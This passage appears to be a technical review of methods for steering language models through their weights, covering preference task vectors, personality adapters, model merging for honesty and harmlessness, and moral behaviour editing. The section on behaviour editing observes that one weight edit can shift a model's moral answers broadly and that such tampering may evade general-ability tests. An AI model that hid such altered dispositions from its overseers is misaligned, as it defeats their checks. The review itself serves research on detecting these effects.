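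Prompting may make this training unnecessary for some pairs of values. Agarwal and Choudhury also told GPT-5-mini, a much larger model from OpenAI, which value to prefer. In English, it complied in 95% to 99% of the dilemmas that involved autonomy, even when the instruction went against its usual preference. When honesty conflicted with justice, it complied 86% of the time if told to put honesty first and 73% if told to put justice first. In Hindi, those figures fell to 62% and 57%. Agarwal and Choudhury conclude that prompting can't overturn a model's entrenched biases, but their results support that only for honesty against justice, and most clearly in Hindi.

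### Reversing a learned preference

Agarwal and Choudhury tried to reverse a preference by subtracting the whole task vector from the original model, but the model then produced unusable output. Fine-tuning had taught it both to prefer one value and to answer the question properly with an A or a B, and negating the vector reversed both.

They needed to separate the two lessons. Suppose the aim is to turn honesty over justice into justice over honesty. The method has four steps:

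1. Subtract the original weights from the honesty-over-justice model to get its task vector, T.
2. Take two other models trained on opposite preferences about a different pair, such as justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice. Average their task vectors. The opposite preferences should mostly cancel, which leaves an instruction-following vector, I.
3. Remove from T whatever lies along I. The amount to remove is c = (T·I)/‖I‖², and the remainder, P = T − cI, should contain only the preference.
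4. Add the instruction-following vector to the original model and subtract the preference, which gives W₀ + γ₁I − γ₂P.

Step 2 adds two opposite fine-tunes to isolate the skill they share. Most people discard this sum and use only the difference, which isolates the preference.

Suppose T is (3, 1) and I is (2, 0), where the first number represents instruction following and the second represents the preference. Then c = (3×2 + 1×0)/(2² + 0²) = 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 × (2, 0) from (3, 1) leaves P = (0, 1). If γ₁ and γ₂ are both 0.5, the final change to the weights is 0.5 × (2, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, −0.5).

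| Change to the original model | Instruction following | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +3 | +1 |
| Subtracting the whole task vector | −3 | −1 |
| Agarwal and Choudhury's method | +1 | −0.5 |

The method flips the preference while keeping the first multiplier positive, so the model can still answer. The researchers found the two multipliers by trying many combinations on 400 held-out dilemmas, and the best values usually fell between 0.3 and 0.8.

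It worked well on the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters. Agarwal and Choudhury report accuracy as a share of what ordinary fine-tuning achieves. By their figures, the larger model kept at least 98% on two of the three pairs and fell as low as 85% on the third, but only in Hindi. Elsewhere the paper puts the usual minimum at 97% or 96%. The smaller model kept at least 93% on justice against autonomy and at least 80% on the other two pairs. Random guessing would keep about 51% on this measure, so 80% is much weaker than it sounds. Results on the human-written dilemmas were similar.

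Reversing a preference without retraining saves less effort than it might seem to, because the method needs three fine-tuned models and labelled dilemmas for tuning the multipliers. A researcher who already has dilemmas labelled for honesty over justice could instead swap the labels and train one new adapter. The method takes less work only when there are many preferences to reverse, since the same instruction-following vector can be reused for all of them. It is mainly of scientific interest, because it suggests that a learned preference is at least partly separable from the skill of answering.

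It is less clear what the reversed model has learned. It may value justice more than honesty, or it may identify the honest option and pick the other one. Every dilemma has only two options, so both explanations predict the same answers. A third option that served neither value would tell them apart.

Agarwal and Choudhury did not compare their method with activation steering, so we can't tell from their results whether a steering vector would have reversed the same preferences as effectively or with less work. Clark's test of weight steering on moral choices is more direct evidence on that question.

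### Preferences that do not chain

Agarwal and Choudhury added a preference vector for honesty over justice to one for justice over autonomy, to see whether the resulting model would put honesty over autonomy. Its answers were nearly random, even after an extensive search for the best multipliers.

Let h, j and a be directions in weight space for honesty, justice and autonomy. Learning to put honesty above justice would add h − j to the weights, and learning to put justice above autonomy would add j − a. The sum is h − a, which is a reason to expect that a model that learns both rankings will also put honesty above autonomy.

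This picture also predicts that the two preference vectors, h − j and j − a, lie 120 degrees apart if h, j and a are equally long and at right angles to each other, because j appears in them with opposite signs. Agarwal and Choudhury instead found that the preference vectors were close to perpendicular, with angles above 80 degrees. Each adapter seems to have learned a separate rule for its own kind of dilemma, rather than drawing on a common scale of values. The researchers therefore claim only a limited kind of modularity, in which a developer can reverse one learned preference but can't build a full ranking of values by adding preferences up.

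### Training a character

Other researchers train broader traits than a single preference. Two large adapter projects start from the recipe in *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which has public code and models. The recipe begins with a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing a character, such as one that is humorous, loving or candid about hard truths.

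In the first stage, a larger teacher model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model being trained answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains a LoRA adapter to make the teacher's answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely. In the second stage, the model writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself, and the researchers train it on 12,000 of these texts. They made adapters for 11 characters on three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

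Maiya and colleagues compared the trained models with activation steering. They used eight wordings of an instruction to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and a classifier tried to identify the character from each reply. Trained models stayed in character best on average. Steering also worked well on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but failed on Qwen 2.5 7B. When a language model judged which of two replies was more coherent, it picked the trained model's reply over the steered model's in 78% of cases on Llama, 94% on Qwen and 82% on Gemma.

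This is evidence for adapters, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers found the steering strength hard to set, and their example of a steered reply is a long string of capital letters and hyphens. Weaker steering might have produced more coherent replies, though perhaps less in character. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own.

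The trained characters mostly kept their general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell about two points with the loving character and about three with the candid one, both within the margin of error. The drops were larger for Qwen on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and so measures accuracy more than honesty. Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the candid character and to 47.4 with the loving one, while Gemma's scores rose slightly with both. Qwen's drops are well outside the error that Maiya and colleagues report, though they describe a deliberately malicious character as the only source of notable losses.

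### Traits as dials

In *Persona Cartography* (2026), Baines and colleagues adapted this recipe to the Big Five personality traits, training one adapter to amplify each trait and another to suppress it. They changed the training pairs so that the teacher writes both answers, one high in the trait and one low, with little else different between them. They found that this gave a cleaner direction than using the untrained model's answer as the rejected one.

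The researchers tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, most thoroughly Llama 3.1 8B. Language-model judges scored the traits in the models' writing, and a multiple-choice test measured how the models described themselves. Each trait rose or fell fairly steadily as the researchers scaled its adapter. Negative scales, which reverse an adapter's effect, also worked. For example, Gemma 3 27B's replies tend to become desperate when a user keeps pressing it to solve an impossible puzzle. Reversing the adapter that amplifies neuroticism reduced this about as well as using the adapter trained to suppress neuroticism.

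This clean reversal contrasts with the garbage output that Agarwal and Choudhury got. The training pairs probably explain much of the difference. When both answers come from the same fluent teacher, training puts less pressure on the adapter to learn formatting or general competence, so flipping its sign does less damage to those abilities. The Llama models could also already hold a conversation, whereas the small models in *Geometry of Values* had to learn the task itself.

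On Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying agreeableness with an adapter made the model comply less often with harmful requests disguised as harmless ones, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Adding the adapter for conscientiousness kept most of the safety gain and avoided most of the needless refusals. In another test, the researchers applied five adapters at once at random scales. Llama's MMLU score usually held steady up to a combined scale of about 2 and was much more likely to fall beyond that. Larger models tolerated stronger changes.

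However, the training recipe itself also changes the model's behaviour. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter with instructions not to shift any of the five traits. On Llama, it changed how often the model apologised for a correct answer almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. Anyone who compares a trait adapter only with the untouched model will therefore attribute the recipe's effects to the trait.

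The researchers also reduced the adapters' rank, which limits how complex the weight change can be, and the traits persisted even at rank 1. A rank-1 adapter can add only one fixed direction to a layer's output, although the input still determines the amount and sign. Steering personality may therefore leave much of the extra freedom from training unused, though steering moral choices may need more of it.

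### A map of 134 traits

The persona-curvature project used the same recipe to study how traits relate to one another. Its methods, results and corrections are recorded in the persona-curvature wiki (2026), which Anthropic's model Claude compiled from the project's files. The researchers trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, one for each of 100 adjectives from a standard Big Five list and 34 from a wider vocabulary. They used the same 445 prompts for every trait. The teacher again wrote both answers in each pair, and wrote the rejected one as a character at the opposite pole of the trait.

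*Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* builds an axis for a Big Five trait by averaging the adapters for its positive adjectives and subtracting the average for its negative ones. This is the contrastive form on a larger scale. The subtraction also removes much of what all the adapters have in common, which can be substantial. In the second stage of training, every adapter picked up one shared direction that was unrelated to its trait. Adding that direction to the original model turned practical advice into first-person speech about feelings.

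The researchers then looked for the main dimensions along which the 134 weight changes differ. According to the project's draft write-up, *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)*, they found five that roughly resemble the Big Five and named them warmth, competence, fearful withdrawal, arousal and imagination. Their similarity scores were between 0.41 and 0.68, below the 0.85 that psychologists usually require to call two such factors a fair match. But the structure did come from the traits, since it vanished when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each adapter's training pairs.

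To test the effect on behaviour, they added each factor's direction to the original weights and had the model answer 24 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers on five scales from 1 to 7 and was not told which intervention had produced them. A coefficient of 2, not 1, equals the size of one trained adapter, according to *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, a page on Personality in weight space's companion site that corrects an earlier error. The table gives the change in each factor's own scale at that strength. Selectivity, from the same site's *Behaviour* page, is how many times as much that scale moved as the other four did on average.

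| Factor | Judged scale | Coefficient −2 | Coefficient +2 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | −2.1 | +1.5 | 10.1 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | −3.5 | +0.7 | 2.8 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | −1.9 | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | −0.6 | +1.5 | 4.4 |
| Imagination | Intellect | −2.1 | +1.1 | 4.2 |

Warmth comes closest to being adjustable on its own, whereas adjusting fearful withdrawal shifts every scale by about the same amount. For four of the five factors, the negative direction had the larger effect, partly because the unmodified model already scored high on some scales and had little room to rise. The negative directions also lowered conscientiousness and intellect together, so some of what looks like the opposite of a trait may be the model getting worse at answering.

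At a coefficient of 4, the model repeated itself word for word on most prompts. The project used this repetition as its main sign of damage, which would miss any loss of knowledge or reasoning that didn't cause repetition. About 59% of the answers also stopped mid-sentence at the length limit, so the judge often had only incomplete answers to assess.

A standard Big Five questionnaire was a poor substitute for reading the model's answers. The researchers gave it to every adapter and, for the 100 adjectives from the Big Five list, compared the results with the judge's scores. The correlation was modest for extraversion (0.40) and conscientiousness (0.32), near zero for intellect (0.04), and slightly negative for agreeableness (−0.15). The unmodified model already agreed with almost every statement. These results are a reason for caution about any steering result that rests on questionnaire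 answers alone, including the smooth shifts in moral concerns that Yu and colleagues produced with steering vectors. A longer test built from concrete scenarios did better and separated high from low on all five traits.

Besides steering a model with a direction in weight space, the researchers can use the direction to calculate, before training, how strongly a training example would push the model along it. When they scored samples of each trait's training data against all 134 adapters, each trait's data scored highest on its own adapter. They then selected new data by this score and trained on it briefly, and the resulting adapters moved towards the chosen directions. The test was small and measured only the weights, not behaviour. If the method proves reliable, a developer could use it to screen a dataset for examples that would make a model less honest.

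The project also shows why angles between weight changes are hard to interpret. The researchers retrained 40 traits from a different random starting point. Each new adapter resembled its own original more than any other adapter, but with a cosine of only 0.018, the two were almost perpendicular. A LoRA adapter responds only to a small part of its input, and its random starting values largely determine which part. Two adapters that learn the same trait from different starts can therefore look almost unrelated. If Agarwal and Choudhury's adapters began from different random values, their preference vectors could be nearly perpendicular for that reason alone, and the angles would reveal little about honesty and justice. This would not affect the failure to chain, which concerns the model's answers.

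### When traits are added together

The two personality projects reached different conclusions about whether adapters combine additively. Baines and colleagues report that they approximately do, but the adapters in the persona-curvature project failed a stricter test, described in *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes*.

Suppose one axis raises extraversion by 1 point and agreeableness by 0.2, and another raises agreeableness by 1 point and leaves extraversion alone. If the effects add, mixing the two should raise extraversion by 1 and agreeableness by 1.2. The researchers made ten mixtures of the Big Five axes, tried each at four strengths, and compared the judged scores on all five scales with the predicted sums. The typical gap was 53% of the predicted effect, about two and a half times the gap that errors by the judge would produce.

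Some of this gap may come from how the researchers scaled the mixtures. They reduced each mixture to the same size as a single axis to avoid making it stronger. In a mixture of two equal parts, each part is then applied at about 71% of its full strength, but they describe the prediction as the sum of the two full effects. Unless their calculation corrects for the scaling, the prediction would be off by about 29% even if the effects added perfectly. This correction might not be enough to make the results additive, because several mixtures missed the prediction by more than 100%.

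According to the project's summary, traits that reinforce each other combine well and opposing traits do not. The evidence for this is thin, because only two of the ten mixtures subtract one trait from another. Extraversion minus conscientiousness missed badly, by 117% to 146% at three of the four strengths, but agreeableness minus intellect missed by 47% to 72%, much like the ordinary mixtures. Some ordinary mixtures also did poorly, including agreeableness plus conscientiousness, which missed by 184% at one strength.

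The two projects also measured different things. Baines and colleagues' clearest example combines an adapter that suppresses conscientiousness with one that amplifies extraversion. Each trait ended up close to where its adapter alone had put it, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. The stricter test counts errors on all five scales equally, so it penalises those unplanned shifts. The projects also used different models, and combining adapters may work less well in a 4-billion-parameter model than in a larger one. A developer who combines two adapters can reasonably expect to get both intended traits, but will have to test the combination to find out what else has changed.

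## The case for merging models and editing chosen responses

Combining two trait adapters is a small-scale form of model merging, which more often combines whole fine-tuned models. Suppose a developer wants to combine three models, one trained for honesty, one to refuse harmful requests and one to be helpful. The developer would usually mix the three training sets and train again, which requires having the original data and choosing the proportions before training starts. Merging requires only the models' weights and runs on an ordinary processor. The developer can also adjust the balance afterwards by changing the coefficient applied to each model.

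Model editing is more targeted than merging. It changes selected weights so that a given prompt gets a given response. Its supporters want to correct one bad answer without retraining the model or affecting its other behavior.

Merging is meant to give a model a disposition, a tendency that shows across many situations, but it can fall short of that. Editing a chosen response is meant to change one answer, though the edit can also affect responses well beyond it.

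### Why merged models interfere

The simplest merge averages the task vectors and adds the result to the original weights. This often works badly, and Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, traced the problem to two causes. First, fine-tuning makes many small weight changes that have little effect on behaviour, and averaging one of these with another model's important change to the same weight shrinks the important change. Second, two models may change the same weight in opposite directions, so the changes partly cancel.

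Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total, and ignore zeros.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed a cruder remedy called DARE ("drop and rescale"). It sets a random fraction p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. Each vector then has fewer nonzero entries that can overlap with those of other vectors.

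In the invented example below, two models each have changes to the same four weights. TIES keeps the largest three changes from each model. With p = 0.5, DARE happens to drop the honesty model's changes to weights 2 and 4 and the harmlessness model's changes to weights 1 and 3. It doubles the remaining changes before averaging.

| Weight | Honesty model | Harmlessness model | Plain average | TIES | DARE, then average |
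|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −3 | −1.4 | −3 | −3 |

Plain averaging halves the large changes to weights 1 and 4, and TIES restores them. On weight 2, where the models' changes conflict, TIES keeps only the honesty model's change, while this random draw of DARE keeps only the harmlessness model's. TIES selects changes by size and DARE drops them at random, and neither method measures which change matters more to the model's behaviour.

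A model can still work after DARE randomly deletes most of its fine-tuning changes because the method scales up the changes it keeps. An entry δ becomes δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, so its expected value is still δ. A layer's output is a sum of such entries multiplied by inputs, so its expected value doesn't change either. Any single draw will differ from that value. For one entry with input x, the expected squared error is δ²x²p/(1 − p), or nine times δ²x² when p is 0.9. These errors stay tolerable only if the entries are small and numerous enough for the errors to average out. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes weights by less than 0.002, which is small enough that DARE could drop 90% or even 99% of the changes with little loss. The method failed after more extensive training, which changed weights by around 0.03.

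TIES modestly outperformed plain task arithmetic in the original tests. On Google's T5-Large, it averaged 76.9 against 73.3, but separate models fine-tuned for each task averaged 88.8. Tests on newer models have been less favourable. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models and tested them on 16 benchmarks. Only plain task arithmetic reliably beat the original models, usually by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the original models' scores, partly because the researchers' tuning led them to scale the TIES merge by 0.1 and the task-arithmetic merge by 1. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports large performance losses from merging eight models. On T5-Large, the losses were about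 as large with TIES and DARE as with plain averaging.

### Merging for honesty

Most research on model merging measures skills such as mathematics and coding. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead asked, in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, whether merging can balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness better than training on mixed data.

They started from two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and sorted ten preference datasets into five groups. Three groups cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately, one combines helpfulness with honesty, and one combines helpfulness with harmlessness. They trained one model per group with DPO, updating all the weights, and merged the five models using 12 existing methods and their own new method, RESM. For comparison, they trained single models on all the data, choosing the mixture in three ways. The best of the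 three, Hummer, filters out datasets whose aims conflict.

The honesty score is the share of 500 HaluEval-Wild prompts that a model answers without making things up, as judged by GPT-4. It tests for hallucination, and none of the prompts give the model a reason to lie.

| Model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 53.50 | 62.17 |
| Trained on honesty data only | 54.67 | 65.20 |
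| Best data mix (Hummer) | 55.60 | 62.05 |
| Plain weight average | 57.78 | 60.60 |
| TIES | 54.33 | 58.73 |
| DARE | 57.00 | 61.05 |
| Breadcrumbs | 59.33 | 60.20 |
| RESM | 58.20 | 61.50 |

On Llama, most merges beat the best data mix. Breadcrumbs, which discards the smallest and the very largest changes, scored highest, and a plain average did almost as well as RESM. On Mistral, every merge scored below the unmodified model, while the data mixes lost only about 0.2 points. Training on honesty data alone did best there, gaining three points. With 500 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so many of these gaps could be chance, including RESM's 2.6-point lead over Hummer on Llama.

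The Mistral merge probably did poorly largely because of the models that went into it. One of the five, trained on joint helpfulness and harmlessness data, scored only 50.60 for honesty. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored 59.00, and honesty training lowered Mistral's average harmlessness score from 76.38 to 72.40. Yang and colleagues conclude that training for honesty and training for harmlessness tend to weaken each other, and a merge that includes both kinds of model has the same problem.

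RESM adds two steps to an existing method, TSVM. TSVM rewrites each model's weight change in a layer as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size, keeps the largest, and adjusts the patterns from different models so that they overlap less. RESM first gives each model a multiplier in each layer, equal to its share of the total size of all the models' outliers. A change is an outlier if it exceeds the average size in its row by more than three standard deviations. If the honesty model's outliers add up to 6 and those of all five models to 20, the honesty model's multiplier is 0.3. RESM then sets the number of patterns to keep at k = d(0.2 + 0.6Ω), where d is the size of the layer and Ω is the share of the layer's weight changes smaller than 0.1.

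The reasoning behind these steps is weak. Yang and colleagues write that the multiplier reduces the influence of models with large outliers, but their formula increases it. The cut-off of 0.1 is also about 50 times larger than the changes that ordinary fine-tuning usually makes. If the cut-off applies to the raw weight changes, as in the formula, Ω is close to 1 in every layer and the number of patterns hardly varies.

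On Llama, RESM's average relative gain over the three qualities was 14.97%, against 10.16% for Hummer. Most of RESM's gain came from harmlessness, which is scored as the average of two tests. On Salad-Bench, which measures whether replies are safe, RESM scored slightly below the unmodified model, at 89.92 against 91.16. On OR-Bench, which measures whether a model answers harmless questions that look dangerous, it rose from 26.97 to 69.27. The merged model was much less prone to needless refusals, but it was no safer. It was also less helpful than the Hummer model, at 59.62 against 60.35, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that data mixing does better on this measure for Llama. They suggest that every preference dataset also teaches helpfulness in its own way, so the five models conflict even on helpfulness.

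Merging looks better when a developer has to add new aims over time. Yang and colleagues trained each model on three datasets in turn and compared the result with a merge of models trained separately from the same original. On Mistral, training in sequence lowered honesty from 62.17 to 57.40, while merging with RESM lowered it only to 59.15. On Llama, training in sequence lowered honesty from 53.50 to 53.20, while merging raised it to 54.50.

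The test prompts differ from the training data, so the gains on Llama, where they are real, reflect more than memorised answers and suggest a somewhat stronger tendency to avoid making things up. The study has no test like MASK, so it can't show whether a merged model would also resist pressure to lie.

Merging also gives a developer only approximate control over the balance between objectives after training. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compared merged models with models trained directly for the same balance between reward and harmlessness. On average, merging came closer to the directly trained model than picking the nearest model already trained, but with 90% of the weight on reward, the merged model fell well short of the directly trained one.

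### Scaling and combining personality traits

*Personality Vector* tests more thoroughly whether merging can adjust a trait by degrees. Its researchers used 100,000 dialogues to fine-tune ten versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. They added each task vector to the original model at 20 strengths, with coefficients from 0.1 to 2. They measured the traits by asking the models questions from a standard personality inventory and having a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5.

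Scaling the vector for a single trait changed that trait's score smoothly, with a correlation above 0.9 between coefficient and score. Agreeableness could be set anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that changes the activations of trait-related neurons. Coefficients above 1 made the trait stronger than it was in the fine-tuned model. With a coefficient of 1 on the low-agreeableness vector, the model wrote that it cared only about useful people, and at 2 it threatened to use and discard the reader.

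Combining all five traits worked less well. The researchers merged every combination of high and low traits at four strengths, making 128 models in all. They capped each coefficient at 0.4 because the models followed instructions less well when the coefficients totaled more than 2.

| Method | Correlation with interview scores |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.83 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 0.65 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.62 |
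| TIES | 0.58 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.58 |
| Neuron activations | 0.43 |

Some of the fall from 0.9 may come from the narrower range of coefficients, since a smaller range gives a weaker correlation even if the coefficients control the traits equally well. The researchers attribute the fall to interference. All ten vectors point partly in the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.3, probably because each also teaches the model to chat in character. DARE helped, while TIES made little difference. Describing the desired traits in the prompt still gave much better control over the interview scores. On a separate measure based on the words the models used to describe themselves, DARE with task arithmetic scored 0.30, about the same as prompting at 0.29.

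Subtracting either the high-trait or the low-trait vector lowered the trait score, so subtraction did not produce the opposite trait. The paper's text reports that subtracting the low-trait vector raised the score, but its own figures show a decrease. The original model scored 2.80 for extraversion, which fell to 1.35 after subtracting the high-extraversion vector and to 2.75 after subtracting the low-extraversion vector. Scores for the other four traits also fell in both cases. Some of the altered models replied that as an AI they had no feelings, so the subtraction had apparently removed part of their ability to answer in character. Agarwal and Choudhury had the same problem when they subtracted a whole task vector.

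The researchers argue that the vectors affect an underlying representation of personality and not just surface wording. The vectors' effects transferred to other languages and characters, which a fixed set of learned answers would not do. The best evidence is that vectors trained only on English dialogues shifted the same traits in Korean and Chinese versions of Llama. The vectors also worked on a model trained to play historical characters, whose Beethoven rose from 2.4 to 3.9 on extraversion and declared himself a genius instead of admitting to shyness.

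They also found that, on personality questions, the fine-tuned models' activations diverged from the original's in the later layers. When they prompted the original model to adopt the same trait, its activations closely matched the fine-tuned model's, with a cosine similarity above 0.90 in every layer. On mathematics problems, fine-tuning made no notable difference. The researchers conclude that the model could already represent these traits and the vectors made them more prominent. This is good evidence of a general change in how the models present themselves, but weaker evidence about their conduct, because the main measures were answers to personality questions and short self-descriptions.

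### Rewriting one response

Researchers developed model editing mainly to change factual claims, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies it to moral judgments, with more than 1,200 edits across four ethical frameworks. Each edit replaces the verdict attached to an action. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), Huang, Tan and colleagues edit both judgments and actions, and call the approach Behavior Editing.

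In one scenario, a student discussing a group project with the other members can credit them for their work or exaggerate his or her own part. An edit changes which action the model takes without changing the scenario. In other scenarios, the researchers keep the action fixed and change whether the model judges it right or wrong.

The main experiments focus on three methods. ROME locates the part of the network thought to store the association and changes a weight matrix there. FT-M fine-tunes a restricted set of weights on the desired response. In-context editing (ICE) puts the desired response in the prompt and changes no weights, so it serves as a prompting baseline. An appendix adds LoRA and two further methods, MEMIT and GRACE, which did about as well.

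ROME shows how an edit can be both precise and leaky. Suppose the edited prompt gives a matrix W the input k, and the model would respond as desired if the output were v instead of Wk. The simplest change that achieves this is

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖².

For any other input x, the edit adds (v − Wk) multiplied by (k·x)/‖k‖² to the layer's output. This change is zero for an input at right angles to k and half its full size for an input that contains half of k. If many moral questions produce similar inputs at that layer, one edit will affect them all. ROME's full formula also uses statistics about typical inputs, to disturb them less.

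### One edit, many moral answers

Huang and colleagues assembled BehaviorBench, a set of 1,001 scenarios from existing collections, to measure such effects. The easiest tier covers everyday social norms. The middle tier covers moral judgments in fairly clear cases, including the easy MoralChoice scenarios. The hardest tier uses 101 of MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios. The researchers tested nine open-weight models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 20 proprietary ones. They could try only ICE on the proprietary models because they didn't have access to the weights.

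On the open-weight models, ROME and FT-M usually produced the intended response in the edited scenario, whether benevolent or harmful. ICE was less consistent. On the proprietary models, it was much better at steering towards good behaviour than bad, and newer models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, resisted harmful instructions better than their predecessors. ICE works through prompting, so this result is not evidence that those models would resist a change to their weights.

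Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and retested the model on other scenarios. They report broad shifts in "moral accuracy", the share of answers that match the benchmark's labels, in every tier and in both directions. Weight edits generally shifted it more than ICE did. They plot the shifts without giving the numbers, so the typical size is hard to tell. In a closer comparison on two Llama models, questions about justice and virtue were easiest to edit and questions about duties were hardest.

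Huang and colleagues interpret the wider shifts as a change in the model's "global moral alignment". A simpler explanation is that teaching the model to call one action wrong may make it readier to say "wrong" about anything. The collections contain roughly equal numbers of good and bad cases, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. A harmful edit that lowered accuracy to that level would be weak evidence of a corrupted disposition. A fall far below 50% would be much stronger evidence, because the model would have to distinguish good cases from bad ones to get most of them wrong. They report no control edit on a morally neutral question, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

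Accuracy is also a doubtful measure in the hardest tier, because BehaviorBench labels one action good even though neither is clearly better. In one case, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and the labelled good action is to refuse. A model that switches from refusing to agreeing would score lower, but it would not necessarily be less moral.

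The wider shifts also conflict with the purpose of editing. Huang and colleagues define a successful edit as one that produces the target response and leaves the model's output on every unrelated input unchanged. By that definition, an edit that changes answers across many moral scenarios has failed, even when the changes are improvements. Because of these shifts, someone with access to the weights could also make a model behave worse in many situations by editing one response.

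Such tampering might be hard to notice. The researchers found that editing Llama-3-8B barely changed its scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The largest drop was from 62.2% to 61.0%, on a set of yes-or-no questions. However, the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, can't be trusted. The researchers report that the unedited model solved 99.6% of the problems, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 78.1% for the same model. A moderate loss of ability would not show up on a test that the model almost always gets right. The other three tests are more credible, and they suggest that a developer who checks only general ability could overlook a substantial change in the model's moral answers.

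## The view that the two are one kind of intervention

ROME changes a weight matrix, but its effect on the layer's output looks much like steering. The edit always adds the same direction, in an amount that depends on the input. Activation addition also adds one direction, but in a fixed amount. Several researchers have concluded that weight edits and activation additions are versions of a single intervention that differ only in how much the added shift can vary between inputs.

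### A constant shift and one that depends on the input

A matrix in a neural network can come with a bias b, a list of numbers that the layer adds to its output whatever the input. The layer then computes Wx + b. Adding a steering vector Δb with coefficient m gives

Wx + (b + mΔb),

so steering with a fixed vector amounts to changing the bias. A weight edit gives

(W + mΔW)x + b = (Wx + b) + mΔWx.

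The vector therefore shifts the output by mΔb, and the weight edit shifts it by mΔWx.

The simplest weight edit has rank one and takes the form uvᵀ. For an input x, it adds (v·x)u to the output, so it adds more of u when x contains more of v. For example, if u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0), the edit adds the first input number to the second output number.

| Input | Shift from uvᵀ | Shift from the constant vector (0, 1) |
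|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes a rank-1 LoRA adapter as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

Any weight edit also contains a steering vector. If x̄ is the average input, then

ΔWx = ΔWx̄ + ΔW(x − x̄).

The first term is the same for every input, and the second averages to zero. In the example, the average input is (0.5, 1), so the constant part is (0, 0.5) and the rest is (0, 1.5) for one input and (0, −1.5) for the other. A constant vector would therefore be a poor substitute for this edit. If the inputs were (2, 1) and (1.8, 1), the constant part would be (0, 1.9) and the rest only (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), so a constant vector would closely match the edit. Whether a vector can replace a weight edit depends on how much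 the layer's inputs vary along the directions that the edit reads.

### One formula for three methods

*Why Steering Works* combines the two cases in one formula:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

where h is the layer's input and h′ its output. Ordinary fine-tuning of the layer changes both W and b, LoRA changes only W, and a steering vector changes only b. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a vector needs only 4,096 new numbers, a sixteenth of what LoRA needs at rank 8.

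The researchers trained all three forms on the same examples, at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. The tasks were a classification test for psychopathic tendencies, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench, a standard steering benchmark. For each prompt they took two matched answers, one that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

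preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)].

Preference is the same kind of score that Clark computes from Yes and No. Utility is high when the model puts most of its probability on the two valid answers, whichever it favours. In the invented figures for the cheating friend, Yes and No always added up to 0.90, so utility stayed at 2.20 while preference rose from −1.61 to +0.22. Suppose a much stronger intervention left 0.20 for Yes and 0.05 for No. Preference would rise to 1.39, but utility would fall to −1.10, because the model would now put three-quarters of its probability on something other than an answer. (With longer answers the measure is cruder, since a sensible reply in different words also counts against utility.)

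All three forms produced curves of similar shape. As the coefficient moved away from zero, preference changed almost linearly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and fell in both directions.

The researchers explain the trade-off by supposing that ordinary text produces activations in a limited region, which they call a manifold. A small shift keeps the activation close to that region. A large one moves it to a place where the later layers no longer process it reliably. They write D(m) for how well the later layers still cope, on a scale from 0 to 1, and model the two curves as

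preference = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility = β′D(m) + c′.

The number α measures how far the shift points towards the target trait. While D is close to 1, preference rises steadily with m. Once D falls, both preference and utility get worse. Utility has no αm term because the researchers assume the shift does not point along the utility direction.

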